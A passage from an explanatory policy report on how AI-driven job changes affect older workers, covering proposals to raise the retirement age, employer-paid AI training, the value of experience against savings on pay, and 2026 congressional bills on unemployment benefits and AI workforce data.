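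In *How to Raise the Social Security Retirement Age While Protecting the Poor*, Andrew Biggs and John Shoven propose raising the age to 69 for everyone and compensating low earners through the benefit formula. Social Security now replaces 90% of the lowest slice of a worker's average earnings, 32% of the next and 15% of the highest. They would change these rates to 106%, 28% and 7%, so that a worker earning a quarter of the national average would lose nothing. They point out that life expectancy at 65 has risen from 13.7 years in 1940 to 20.6 today. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities replies that it has hardly risen since 1983 for the bottom half of earners. Because the protection depends on lifetime earnings, it would do little for a well-paid accountant who cannot find work at 62.

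Raising taxes would avoid this problem. A bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, would apply payroll taxes to income above $250,000. The taxes now apply only to income up to $184,500.

### Training and paid practice time

If people are leaving because AI is hard to learn late in a career, employers could make it easier to learn. BenefitsPRO's *Older workers urged to embrace AI to extend their careers* (2026) describes a January 2026 brief that AARP commissioned from the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The institute recommended continued investment in older workers' digital and AI skills, more employer training in real working conditions, and paid time to practise with AI tools. It also found that older workers face stereotypes about their readiness for new technology and have uneven access to training.

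In the earlier calculation, a 63-year-old who retires at 65 would spend $8,000 worth of her time on practice to gain $4,000. If her employer pays for those hours, she gains the $4,000 at no cost to herself. Her employer would then have only two years to recover the expense, or four if the training persuaded her to stay until 67.

Whether training persuades people to stay in work is uncertain. AARP's *Guiding AI Forward* says that Urban Institute researchers interviewed business leaders, AI experts and workplace education providers. Such interviews can show what employers want, but not whether trained workers retire later. AARP also reports that more older workers are interested in AI training than receive it, which suggests that at least some would take it if offered.

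The spread of computers provides indirect evidence that learning to use AI might delay retirement. Older people who used computers tended to retire later, but those who planned to keep working also had more reason to learn. A large employer could test the idea by offering a random half of its staff over 55 paid time to practice with AI and comparing how many in each half were still working two years later.

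Some older workers may not need much training if they work closely with people who have it. Hudomiet told AARP that older professors who could not use computers knew which research questions mattered and worked with students who had the technical skills. Hailey D'Elia, a co-author of the Urban Institute brief, describes a similar arrangement in which younger staff take AI's answers to experienced colleagues to check.

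Most workers are likely to learn AI through an employer, which doesn't help people who have already lost their jobs. AARP notes that jobseekers may be unable to afford courses, or may lack a computer or broadband. If slow hiring is the main problem, even a well-trained applicant may wait a long time for an offer.

### Experience against savings on pay

Thomas Simons, chief US economist at the investment bank Jefferies, told clients in August that businesses may see some immediate benefit from having fewer highly paid older workers. Over time, he expects businesses to suffer from losing those workers' skills and the chance to pass them on, as Scheid reports.

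Joseph Fuller, a professor of management practice at Harvard Business School, told Scheid that AI makes this loss more serious. Someone who knows a company's customers and history can recognise when an AI system's output makes no sense, while a better-educated newcomer may miss it. Fuller expects employers to pay more for such knowledge as they hand more work to AI.

These are predictions, and the wage data so far support them only in some occupations. Some employers also act as though the savings matter more, including Microsoft, which paid long-serving staff to retire. One reason may be that the savings are much easier to measure. A firm that replaces someone on $120,000 with someone on $80,000 can see the $40,000 in its accounts, but would struggle to estimate how many mistakes the first person would have caught.

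The loss would be harder to repair if AI also took over the work that gives younger staff experience. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes skills-based hiring, warned at a Senate hearing in July that a company that automates the demanding parts of jobs may later have no one to promote to supervisor (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, 2026).

Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, argues for phased exits, counselling and mentoring when employers give notice of mass layoffs. Hills, a former president of The Washington Post, is mainly concerned with the loss of purpose people feel when work ends, but phased exits could also help employers by giving workers time to pass on what they know.

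### Bills in Congress since July 2026

Members of Congress have introduced several bills to protect workers from AI, many of them focused on training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Some of the bills would matter particularly to older people, though the sponsors present them as measures for workers in general.

The most relevant bill is Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced on 23 October. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that it would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%. The usual maximum is now 26 weeks. Older workers are more likely to need the extra time. At the job-finding rates of the 2010s, about 30% of unemployed male graduates aged 55 to 69 would still be looking after six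 months, compared with 15% of young male graduates. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, so the extension would not currently apply.

The bill would also pay people displaced by technological change for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain. That could help a 60-year-old who cannot afford to study without an income. But Ruth might have trouble qualifying if she had to show that she lost her job because of technology. Democrats were in the minority in the Senate when Wyden introduced the bill, but they take control of both houses in January 2027.

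Two other Democrats introduced bills before Wyden did. In August, Representative Casar announced a House bill against mass unemployment caused by AI (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). In September, Senator Mark Kelly announced a bill to create a federal trust fund for workers and jobseekers, funded by the companies that benefit most from AI (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Supporters quoted in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) say it would pay for job training and for paid work that leads to a credential.

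The July hearing concerned an older, bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. It would add questions about AI use at work to federal surveys and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The disclosures would not cover people who are out of work because firms have stopped hiring, but the survey questions could show whether older workers leave more often where employers have adopted AI. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, asked the senators to also add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Researchers could then follow programmers and accountants over 55 from one employer to the next, without relying on a survey that loses track of anyone who moves.
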